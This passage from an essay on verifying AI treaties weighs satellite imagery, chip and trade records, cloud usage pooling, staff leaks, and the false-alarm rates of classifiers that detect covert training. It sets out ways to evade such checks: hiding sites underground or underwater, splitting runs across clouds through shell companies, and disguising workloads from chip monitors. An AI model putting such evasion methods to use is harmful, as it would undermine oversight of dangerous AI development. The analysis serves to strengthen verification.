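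Images can therefore expose a false statement about a known site, but they would have been much less helpful for discovering this one. In May 2024, five months before the announcement, images of the site showed only some storage units and two fenced construction yards, which could have belonged to almost any project.

The other case is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The analyst identified three substations and estimated from the size of one that it could supply about 150 megawatts. The local utility's later statements roughly matched this estimate. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Estimates this rough can show that a site is very large, but not whether it exceeds a limit of, say, 250 megawatts.

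The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding previously unknown data centres and says that automated detection "remains primarily conceptual".

### What an image cannot settle

A classifier is likely to miss AI sites that lack the usual features. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. A classifier is also likely to mistake ordinary cloud data centres for AI sites, because they need halls, chillers and generators too. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data centres' electricity.

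An image of a data centre reveals little about the chips inside or what they are used for. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company uses a known site, and it usually has to guess the type and number of chips from the site's power and what its owner has been buying.

A verifier can also look for the same building through its electricity use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 100,000 H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts, which would stand out in a utility's records. But the suspected state controls those records, and a metal smelter can draw as much. Grid data are most useful when combined with images, for instance if a new high-voltage line leads to a building with no visible industry.

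An operator could avoid the grid by generating power on site, but that usually adds visible equipment. Aerial photographs of Colossus in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, when xAI had permission for only 15. Scher and Thiergart point to naval reactors, which would be harder to spot. They think a state could power a secret site with several of them, though it would be difficult. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each with an electrical output of tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

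Building underground would hide the halls, so a classifier trained on ordinary data centres would probably miss the site. The operator would still have to dig the site, bring in power and get rid of the heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a 130-megawatt site has to release about 130 megawatts of heat through vents, cooling towers or water.

Water may be the best place to hide a data centre's heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a 150 to 200 megawatt site on the seabed and concludes that satellites would be unlikely to detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. An underground site on the coast might also be able to discharge its heat into the sea.

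Teague and colleagues think a state is unlikely to build a data centre underwater, mainly because the hardware for large training runs needs constant repairs. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Construction would also be conspicuous, since only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and they can be tracked by their transponders. Teague and colleagues think a state would more probably build underground or disguise the site as a factory.

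### A target that shrinks

Chips are also becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so after t years the power needed for the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s is

P(t) = 130 MW / 1.6ᵗ

After three years, the site needs 32 megawatts, roughly a quarter of the original figure (1.6³ is about 4.1). Each site could be smaller still if the operator spread the work over 20 sites, each with the equivalent of 5,000 H100s. Better algorithms could also shrink the sites, because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of about three a year according to another estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. The table applies these rates, assuming that they hold steady and that the run takes the same time.

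| Years of progress | Same computing capacity, one site | Same computing capacity, each of 20 sites | Same model capability, one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 6.5 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 81 MW | 4.1 MW | 27 MW |
| 2 | 51 MW | 2.5 MW | 5.6 MW |
| 3 | 32 MW | 1.6 MW | 1.2 MW |

A site with fixed computing capacity needs less power over time, and how soon it escapes a search depends on the smallest site that images can reveal. The Federation of American Scientists limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings. The site would shrink to 50 megawatts in about two years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic in *How to Catch a GPU*, where they write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts and might fail below that. This lower limit would give the verifier about five and a half years.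 But they take it from earlier work, and the claim of reliability is hard to accept without a test in which someone searches for sites of that size without knowing where they are.

Given the figures in the last column, an agreement with a fixed limit on training operations will permit more capable models each year. Lowering the limit would prevent this, but the verifier would then have to search for ever smaller sites.

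However, the power needed shrinks only if the operator can get new chips. Someone who hid 100,000 H100s before the agreement began and cannot replace them will still need 130 megawatts three years later. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the verifier only has to search for chips that already existed at the start. Controlling the chip supply would also keep some hidden sites large enough to see.

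Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more promising than looking for secret data centres. They expect that a state could hide clusters of 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about as much power as 5,500 American homes. They also expect that the state would accept a 30% higher cost to spread a training run over 20 of these clusters. They add that a search for data centres would lead inspectors to many buildings without AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. They would still monitor the construction of data centres as well as the chips.

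Baker and colleagues suggest that satellite and aerial images, including infrared, could help find hidden sites, especially when combined with inspections of suspect buildings. Inspections make the classifier's limits easier to accept because an inspector inside the building can see whether the racks hold AI chips, so a false alarm would lead to a wasted visit rather than a false accusation.

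## Can records of chips, money and people reveal a hidden project?

Before a secret data centre can run, someone has to set up companies, buy chips, lease land, order a power connection and hire staff. Each step may leave a record with a customs service, bank, utility or job site. One record proves little, since thousands of honest firms do the same things, but several together might look odd.

A 2026 forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests searching these records much as banks do for anti-money-laundering (AML) checks. The system would gather public data on company ownership, hardware purchases, shipments, construction, electricity, hiring, satellite images and water use, and link it in one network. The author calls the idea "very raw" and took the list of possible data sources from a chatbot. The post doesn't explain how to score the network, and it reports no test.

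### From separate records to a suspicious pattern

Such a network is called a graph. Its nodes are companies, people, addresses and sites, and its edges are the links between them, such as ownership, a shared director or a shipment. To build it, software first has to work out which records refer to the same company or person. This is hard when names appear in several alphabets, and harder when someone has chosen new names to hide. A wrong match can link an innocent firm to a smuggler, and a missed match can break the only chain of links to a hidden site.

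The software can then look for companies that differ from others of their kind. It would give a high score to a firm founded four months ago that imports $50 million worth of servers, or to one that shares an address and a director with a known smuggler. If there are enough past cases, a classifier can also learn which combinations of features tended to precede them.

Another check compares quantities, as nuclear inspectors do when they account for uranium:

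unexplained chips = chips bought − chips resold − chips found at known sites

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China, cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 would justify a visit, though it does not prove smuggling, because some chips might have been in storage.

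In another case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that passed many of them on to China. According to the indictment, that company could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Comparing its orders with its floor space and power supply might have exposed the company early.

### What machine learning found in nuclear trade

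The closest tested precedent comes from nuclear trade. *Signals in the Noise*, a report from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes NTI's two-year pilot with C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit networks. They used only publicly available information to look for companies that help states obtain nuclear equipment illegally. NTI knew which goods and buyers mattered, and C4ADS managed the data and built the tools.

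The team analysed trade networks, and used machine learning to prepare the data faster and to pick out companies for analysts to review. They found that the best way to choose a model was to try several on the actual data, which takes good data sets and people who know the subject.

Machine learning picked out 50 new leads from more than four million records. Automated preparation saved analysts hundreds of hours and helped identify twice as many potentially high-risk companies and people as earlier manual work. The US government put at least ten of these companies and people on an export control list during the project.

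Those listings give the software's findings some confirmation, because a government with its own sources thought the evidence strong enough to act on. No automated search for data centres has had that kind of confirmation. But NTI's summary gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or count of how many of the 50 leads turned out to be innocent, and nobody knows how many networks the software missed. NTI's suggestion that evading detection may one day be impossible goes well beyond these results.

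NTI also reports that trade patterns differ between regions and that some places publish much less data than others. This matters for an AI agreement because the state most worth watching may publish the least.

I would expect AI projects to be harder to find this way than nuclear ones.

Few companies have an innocent reason to buy parts for uranium centrifuges, but thousands buy AI chips for legitimate uses. Investigators can also learn from decades of nuclear procurement cases. The closest thing to labelled examples for AI is a short list of chip-smuggling cases. Most of these involve traders seeking profit, and a state hiding a project would not need to advertise for buyers as a trader might.

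C4ADS has since covered chips too. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that US rules already require exporters to trace the end users of their products, and that official guidance lists warning signs for resellers and distributors. It still finds gaps in enforcement and recommends stricter checks on intermediaries.

### How many chips the records miss

The smuggling figures suggest how incomplete the records are. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Indictments and press investigations suggest that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025. The itemised cases range down to a college student with six chips, but Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of the itemised total.

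Epoch AI estimates the true number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first starts with the total from alleged cases, reduces it to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and scales it up to account for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the sellers.

| Estimate | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
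|---|---|---|
| From chips leaving legal channels | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| From sales inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time and roughly a third of China's. If all those chips worked on one training run at half speed, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three and a half days.

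Most of the uncertainty in the first method comes from the share of smuggling that becomes public. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If that is 80% of the total, the total is about 190,000, but if it is 10%, the total is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's median estimate of the share that becomes public is about 25%. Its upper limit is 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. The median draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because no one has measured the share for chips.

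The combined range may also be too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, which shrinks the range if their errors are unrelated, but both estimates rely partly on the same press investigations, so their errors may be related. The closeness of earlier estimates to this one doesn't add much support, because they share sources and methods. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, based its 2025 figure on one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the same think tank.

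A verifier could check the supply records against demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's computing power in two ways, by counting the chips China has obtained and by working backwards from the computing needed to train and serve its models. If a country appears to use more computing than it has bought, some purchases are missing from the records. This check would not catch a secret project that never releases a model, because such a project adds nothing to visible demand.

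Many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres rather than secret projects. Selling them is legal within China, which is partly why journalists could find the sellers. If an agreement made those sales illegal, the market would become harder to observe.

### Splitting a run between cloud providers

An operator can also rent chips instead of buying them. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some criminals split a large sum into smaller deposits, which is called structuring. Compute structuring splits a training run in the same way. Someone who wants to use 2 × 10²⁶ operations under a limit of 10²⁶ could buy 4 × 10²⁵ from each of five cloud companies. They could train at the first company, then copy the weights to the second and continue there, and so on. Each company would see a job well below the limit.

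Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that cloud companies could expose a project split among them by pooling their records. The simplest check is to add up one customer's usage across all the companies. Timing would also help if a job at one company repeatedly starts just after a job at another ends. The transfer of the model between companies might help too, because a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

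However, the sum is accurate only if each customer is correctly identified. Five shell companies with separate bank accounts would look like five small customers, and only a graph of owners, directors and payments could link them. Large honest customers would also exceed the limit, since the sum includes inference and many permitted training runs. The cloud companies would need workload classifiers, like those *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes, to count only the training.

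Pooling also has to cross borders. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The Chinese technology company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. At half speed, those chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. Such rentals are generally legal under US law, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude them.

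Pooled records would work best against a company hiding from its own government or from several cooperating governments. A state that wanted to break an agreement could order its cloud companies to falsify their records, or it could use its own data centres and leave no rental record.

### How much could a state keep back?

The most detailed estimate of how much computing a state could hide is in *AI 2040* (also known as Plan A), a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a path in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* names John Halstead as the lead on modelling covert projects.

 

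Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises the plan in three steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move the chips to data centres that both sides can audit. The first step relies on the fact that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimates that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that states could declare, according to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

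Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed some of the scenario's text, reports an estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to the project's analysis, quoted by a reader in the comments on the follow-up post *Plan A*, a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing (an 80% interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts the median at roughly 0.5%. The 98.5% estimate therefore seems to reflect the pessimistic end of the range.

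Alexander also applies the 98.5% to China's chips alone, which makes the plan sound safer than it is. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about 9% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so it would have to hide more than 5% of its own computing to hide 0.5% of the world's, and about 15% to hide 1.4%.

The estimate also assumes that the United States enforces the plan's policies competently. Chip records have not been that reliable so far, since smuggled chips alone made up about 3% of world capacity. The estimate and the 3% figure can both be right, because most smuggled chips may be in buildings that inspectors would find, and the world's stock is growing fast. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 660,000 would be only 0.3% of that.

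The danger of a small hidden share of computing depends on how fast it lets a project advance. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would slow an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a factor of about six, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% of the computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

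Ideas are harder to keep from a covert project than chips. Plan A would require companies to publish their training methods, and the co-author estimates that a covert project could then use 38% of the legal projects' total progress, compared with 7% under the strictest secrecy. The same co-author puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or comes close enough to force its members to act, at around 20%. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and the follow-up post says that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". All these figures are judgements fed into a model, not results from a trial search for hidden chips.

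### What people give away

A hidden project also needs staff, any of whom might talk. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each site, and MIRI argues that the operator could never be sure they would all keep quiet, especially if the treaty protected and rewarded whistleblowers.

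The risk grows quickly with the number of people. If each of n people has an independent chance p of revealing the project in a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With invented values of 2,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance for each, the formula gives about 86%. With 100 people, it gives less than 10%. In practice the chances are not independent, because a state can isolate the whole staff or threaten their families, so the formula probably exaggerates the risk for a large project in a repressive country.

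Recruitment may reveal a hidden project even if nobody involved talks about it. A verifier could look for job advertisements for data-centre technicians in a town with no known data centre, or for specialists who leave different employers and move to the same place. A state could avoid advertising by transferring people from its universities and companies, but their absence might be noticeable.

The best-known case of this kind dates from 1942. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped to discover that uranium atoms can split spontaneously, looked through foreign journals for responses and found that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April to urge a Soviet programme.

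Flyorov was right, but the gap in the journals could not show how far the work had gone, because American physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, before there was a large bomb project. The gap supported what Soviet intelligence already had reason to believe, since Soviet spies had obtained British documents about a uranium bomb in 1941.

A modern version could compare each researcher's output with their own past. Someone who publishes three papers a year at random times has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of publishing none in a given year. If twenty such people in one speciality all stop at once, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though a new employer could explain it.

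When a whole field of physics stopped publishing in 1942, there were few possible innocent explanations. But an AI researcher may now stop publishing without doing anything forbidden, after joining a company that keeps its methods secret to protect its profits. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes how American AI companies have abandoned an earlier norm of openness, under which OpenAI published the details of GPT-3 in 2020 and Google published research on how models improve with scale in 2022.

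Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90% of researchers who join a secret state project stop publishing. If only 2% of other researchers stop in the same period, silence has a likelihood ratio of 45. If 60% of comparable researchers stop because they work for secretive companies, the ratio falls to 1.5, and silence is almost no evidence of a secret state project.

Automation could further weaken the traces that a project's staff leave. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A hidden project would then need far fewer scientists, but it would still need people to install and repair the machines.

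An agreement could restore some of the signal by requiring every legal project to publish its research, as Plan A proposes. A group of specialists who stopped publishing would then stand out again. A state could respond by keeping their names on routine papers, so a verifier would have to check whether the work was really theirs.

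## How many false alarms would there be when violations are rare?

If most operators comply with an agreement, even a good classifier may raise more false alarms than true ones, because the chance that an alarm is correct depends on how common violations are as well as on the classifier's likelihood ratio.

### From one alarm to a probability

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

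odds of a violation after an alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 sites and five of them are breaking the agreement. Before any alarm, the odds for each site are 5 to 995. Suppose also that the classifier has the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for chip telemetry, a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Those rates describe 30-second recordings in a laboratory, not whole sites, so they serve here only to show the arithmetic. The likelihood ratio is 98.9/3.06, or about 32.3, which gives

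(5/995) × 32.3 ≈ 0.162

Odds of 0.162 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.162/1.162, or about 14%. Counting sites gives the same answer. The classifier flags almost all of the five violators and about 30 of the 995 honest sites, so about 5 of its 35 alarms are correct.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on how the verifier uses the flags. Inspectors who visited all 35 flagged sites would find about five violators, but they would probably find none at 35 sites chosen at random. If the verifier publicly accused every flagged operator, however, about six out of seven accusations would be false.

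Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few violations. A perfect detection rate would raise the 14% only to 14.1%, but a false-alarm rate ten times lower would raise it to 62%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same point about software that detects intrusions into computer systems. In its example, a computer installation logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that people in the field still don't have a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

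Nobody knows the base rate for secret AI projects. The table shows how much it matters, using the same borrowed rates.

| Violators among the sites | Chance that one alarm is correct | The same, with a false-alarm rate ten times lower | Chance that a site is violating after alarms from two independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 63% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 14% | 62% | 84% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 24% | 51% |
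| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 9% |

The base rate of violations also depends on the verifier, because operators decide whether to cheat partly based on their chance of getting caught. Game theorists model this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) treats false alarms and missed violations as a natural part of such models, since inspectors can rarely watch everything. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an arms-control version in which an inspector who commits in advance to a random pattern of visits can induce the other side to obey as long as some visits remain.

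If deterrence works that well, almost every alarm will be false, so a high share of false alarms doesn't show that a classifier is failing. That share may still wear down the people who have to respond. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and ships that suggest most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

The absence of an alarm can be much less reassuring if violators disguise their projects. At the borrowed rates, a site that raises no alarm has about a one in 17,500 chance of being a violator. If all five violators used the disguise that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% of the time, the chance would be about one in 340, which is not much better than the one in 200 that the verifier started with.

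### When a second test helps

A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same rates as the first and is independent of it, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 32.3 again, from 0.162 to about 5.2, which raises the probability of a violation to 84%. The second test flags only about one of the 30 or so honest sites that the first test flagged.

Two tests are independent if an honest site that sets off the first is no more likely than any other honest site to set off the second, and the same holds among violators. Tests often fail this condition because several traces can share one innocent cause. When a company builds a commercial data centre, a satellite may photograph the new hall, the local utility may record a large new load, customs may register a shipment of chips, and job sites may advertise for technicians. The classifiers for all four traces could raise alarms,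 but the verifier would learn only that somebody built a data centre.

If half of the honest sites flagged by the first test also set off the second, the second alarm raises the probability of a violation from 14% to only 24%. To avoid overconfidence, the verifier has to measure the second test's false-alarm rate among honest sites that have already failed the first.

Two sensors on the same chip may have this problem too. Processing prompts can resemble training in both telemetry and current measurements, so a period of heavy prompt processing might trigger false alarms from both classifiers.

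It is more useful to look for traces that would not appear if the innocent explanation were true. For example, a large site that exchanges almost no data with the internet is unlikely to be running a public chatbot, though it might be doing permitted training.

Combining related traces can also help if the verifier knows exactly how they are related. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulates a plant that enriches uranium for ordinary customers. In about one shipment in five, the plant also secretly produces a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%. For each shipment, the monitor knows only the time since the last one and the plant's average power consumption.

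The plant hides the extra work by running at slightly higher power for slightly longer. Shipments take from about 17 to 53 days, depending on the order, and the secret kilogram adds less than two days to a 34-day order. The average power rises by one standard deviation, which is well within its usual variation. But the total energy used, which is power multiplied by time, is nearly constant for a given level of enrichment, and the secret kilogram increases it by more than six standard deviations.

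Yılmaz and colleagues compared four detectors. Three analysed time and power separately, and the fourth grouped shipments by type of customer and analysed energy and power together. Only the fourth detected the diversion with a reasonable delay, and it did best at every false-alarm rate tested. Like the fourth, two of the other detectors added up evidence from one shipment to the next, but they still failed, so the gain came mainly from combining the data.

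The result comes from a simulation that favored the monitor. The monitor first learned from 1,000 shipments known to be free of diversion, and the plant did not adapt to the joint method. AI projects also leave few traces that are related so exactly. The closest equivalent might be comparing a site's cooling capacity with the number of chips its owner declares. But power estimates from images are rough, so this comparison would reveal only a large discrepancy.

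### Alarms across a whole fleet

A false-alarm rate that seems low on one chip can be unmanageable across a large data centre. Kimpson's one-class monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At the same rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would raise

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000 alarms an hour

No inspectorate could investigate each of these alarms. But a single alarm is very weak evidence about the rate. If false alarms occur at random, one alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent with a fleet-wide rate of about 290 to 63,000 an hour (95% confidence interval). For token generation, which the test barely covered, Kimpson's upper limit corresponds to 630,000 alarms an hour fleet-wide.

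A longer test would narrow the range. If the true rate is r alarms an hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

If false alarms occur at an average rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours falls below 5% when rT is greater than about 3, so T hours without an alarm rule out rates above about 3/T. To show that 100,000 chips would raise fewer than one false alarm a day in total, a verifier would need 7.2 million chip-hours without an alarm. One chip would take more than 800 years to run for that many hours, but the whole fleet would take three days. The verifier would have to be sure that the fleet did only permitted work during those days, which may be the hardest part.

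Verifiers can avoid responding to most individual alarms by pooling them across chips. A large training run uses many chips at once, so verifiers can act only when an unusual number of chips trigger alarms at the same time.

Suppose a hall has 1,000 chips, and each sets off a false alarm in 3.06% of 30-second windows. On average, about 31 chips will be in alarm at any time. If the errors are independent, the number of chips in alarm will reach 60 only about once a year. Now suppose the operator hides a training run on 100 of the chips, using the disguise that the classifier catches just 43% of the time. The average number in alarm rises to about 70, and at least 60 chips are in alarm in more than 90% of windows. A run on 20 chips would go undetected, but it would be too small to matter under most proposed limits.

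The verifier can also pool alarms over time, as the day-long test at the data centre's meter does. Both kinds of pooling work only against errors that vary at random. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites, and its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes random from systematic errors in measurements of uranium and plutonium. Random errors average out over repeated measurements, but systematic errors stay the same however often the inspector measures.

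A one-class model would make systematic errors on permitted AI-chip work that is missing from its reference recordings. If an operator began such work on all 1,000 chips in the hall, they would all trigger alarms at the same time and keep triggering them. Pooling the results would then make the verifier almost certain that a violation had happened when it had not.

Waiting for more evidence also gives a violator time to finish. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma in computer security, where acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. For an AI agreement, the longest acceptable wait depends on how fast a forbidden run could finish. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100 chips could finish in about 23 days.

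Nuclear inspectors have not always had that much time. The IAEA aimed to detect the diversion of weapons-usable material within a month, although it estimated that a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

### Why laboratory rates may not hold

These calculations assume that a classifier performs as well in use as it did in testing. In the nationwide search for refineries, the share of detections that were correct fell mainly because of the lower base rate. For hidden AI projects, the detection and false-alarm rates might change as well.

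Researchers need a set of known violations to measure a classifier's detection rate, but nobody has a list of secret AI projects. A future list of exposed projects would leave out the best-hidden ones, so a classifier tested on it would seem to have a higher detection rate than it really had.

Researchers could train a classifier on declared AI projects in place of hidden ones, but a hidden project might look different. A company chooses a site for cheap power and quick construction, while a state hiding a project might accept higher costs to use an old factory or a military base. Cochran mentions a nuclear precedent at Dimona, where Israel for years hid a plant for extracting plutonium beneath a reactor. A classifier trained on separate, openly built plants would have been unlikely to recognise it.

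Changes in technology can also make old examples misleading. Early uranium enrichment relied on gaseous diffusion, which needs huge buildings and a great deal of electricity. Centrifuges do the same work with far less space and electricity. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant occupying about 500 square metres and using less than 100 kilowatts could make 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium a year, the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. A detector trained on diffusion plants could miss a plant like this.

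AI hardware changes much faster than enrichment technology did. Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia chips released since 2020, so their results may not apply to chips from Huawei, AMD or Google. A new training method could change the timing pattern of the computation even on familiar chips. Conditions can also change from one day to the next. On the single chip Kimpson tested, 9% of idle windows exceeded the one-class model's alarm threshold on one day, compared with 0.1% the day before.

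A verifier could partly make up for the lack of real examples with red-team exercises, in which a friendly team tries to hide a project without telling the people running the classifier where or when. These exercises provide labelled examples and measure the detection rate directly, but a strong claim requires many of them. If the classifier caught all of 20 hidden runs, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86% (at 95% confidence). It would have to catch 271 in a row to show that the rate was at least 98.9%. The result would also apply only to the kinds of disguise the team had tried.

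Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, wants such tests to have threats agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and published margins of error. Daley would leave the most sensitive tests to a jointly trusted panel, which would keep the methods secret so that nobody could use them to evade detection.

Simulated projects are cheaper. Researchers could add thousands of invented networks of shell companies, chip shipments and job advertisements to real records, then check whether a classifier finds them. However, the classifier might learn to recognise the habits of the people who wrote the simulation rather than signs of a real project. A fairer test would use fake projects designed by a separate team, preferably one with experience running data centres or investigating smuggling.

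One-class models do not need examples of violations, but they can flag legal sites as unusual, such as the first data centre in a country to use a new cooling system. Axelsson warned in 2000 that an attacker can also train such a system to treat illicit activity as normal, as in Kimpson's tests with contaminated recordings.

A classifier's false-alarm rate is much easier to check than its rate of missed violations, because honest sites are plentiful and inspectors can visit the ones it flags. To look for missed violations, the verifier could inspect some unflagged sites at random. But even if the classifier had missed all five violators in the example, 50 random visits would find none of them about 77% of the time.

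### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on the costs of the different mistakes. Suppose that an inspection would settle whether a site is breaking the agreement. It is then worth inspecting if

odds of a violation > cost of a wasted inspection / cost of a missed violation

A false accusation is another kind of mistake, and usually a more expensive one than a wasted visit, since it could lead to retaliation or the collapse of the agreement. The verifier therefore needs a second, higher threshold for making an accusation:

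odds of a violation > cost of a false accusation / cost of a missed violation

If we assume, for illustration, that a wasted inspection does 1 unit of harm, a missed violation 100 and a false accusation 1,000, the verifier should inspect when the probability of a violation exceeds about 1% and accuse when it exceeds about 91%. In the example with five violators among 1,000 sites, the probability for each site is 0.5% before any alarm, which is too low to justify an inspection. One alarm raises it to 14%, which is high enough. Two independent alarms raise it to 84%, which is still too low for an accusation, so the verifier should inspect first.

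The verifier sets the classifier's threshold by dividing the required odds of a violation by the odds before the alarm. For an inspection, this gives 0.01/(5/995), or about 2, so the alarm should go off at any score that is at least twice as common among violations as among permitted work. If only one site in 10,000 were a violator, the score would have to be about 100 times as common. A verifier with too few inspectors to follow up every alarm could visit only the sites most likely to be violators.

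These calculations require a score that varies smoothly with the strength of the evidence, which some classifiers do not provide. The classifier that Kimpson built for comparison gave 98.8% of its calibration recordings a score of exactly zero. The rule for setting its threshold therefore also gave zero, so a single vote for "training" among 500 decision trees was enough to flag a window that the classifier had already identified as AI work. A slight change in permitted work could have caused many more false alarms.

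The IAEA limits its workload by setting the false-alarm probability before it runs a statistical test, usually at a low level such as 1%. Its standard sampling plans aim for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of detection, depending on the case. It also has procedures for following up anomalies, which normally have innocent causes, according to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*.

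Choosing the threshold in advance also makes it harder for either side to change it to get the answer it wants. *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* makes this point about tests for election fraud. It adds that a threshold should in principle reflect the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, but that analysts usually pick a conventional figure such as 5% or 1%.

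Rival states may disagree about how much harm false alarms and missed violations do. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each inspection was also an opportunity to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

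The same disagreement could arise over a single alarm from a classifier. If one site in 1,000 is a violator, the alarm has about a 3% chance of being correct. A state that considers a missed violation 100 times as bad as a wasted inspection would want to visit the site. A state that considers it only 10 times as bad, perhaps because it fears what the inspectors might learn, would want at least a 9% chance before letting them in.

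## What does it cost to hide from a classifier?

No detector will catch every disguise, so a verifier needs to know how much extra time and money each one requires. A disguise threatens an agreement if it requires little of either, even when the operator applies it to thousands of chips for months. A disguise that triples the length of a forbidden run may not be worth using, even if it works.

The table sets the worst results from the experiments of 2026 beside the costs that the researchers measured.

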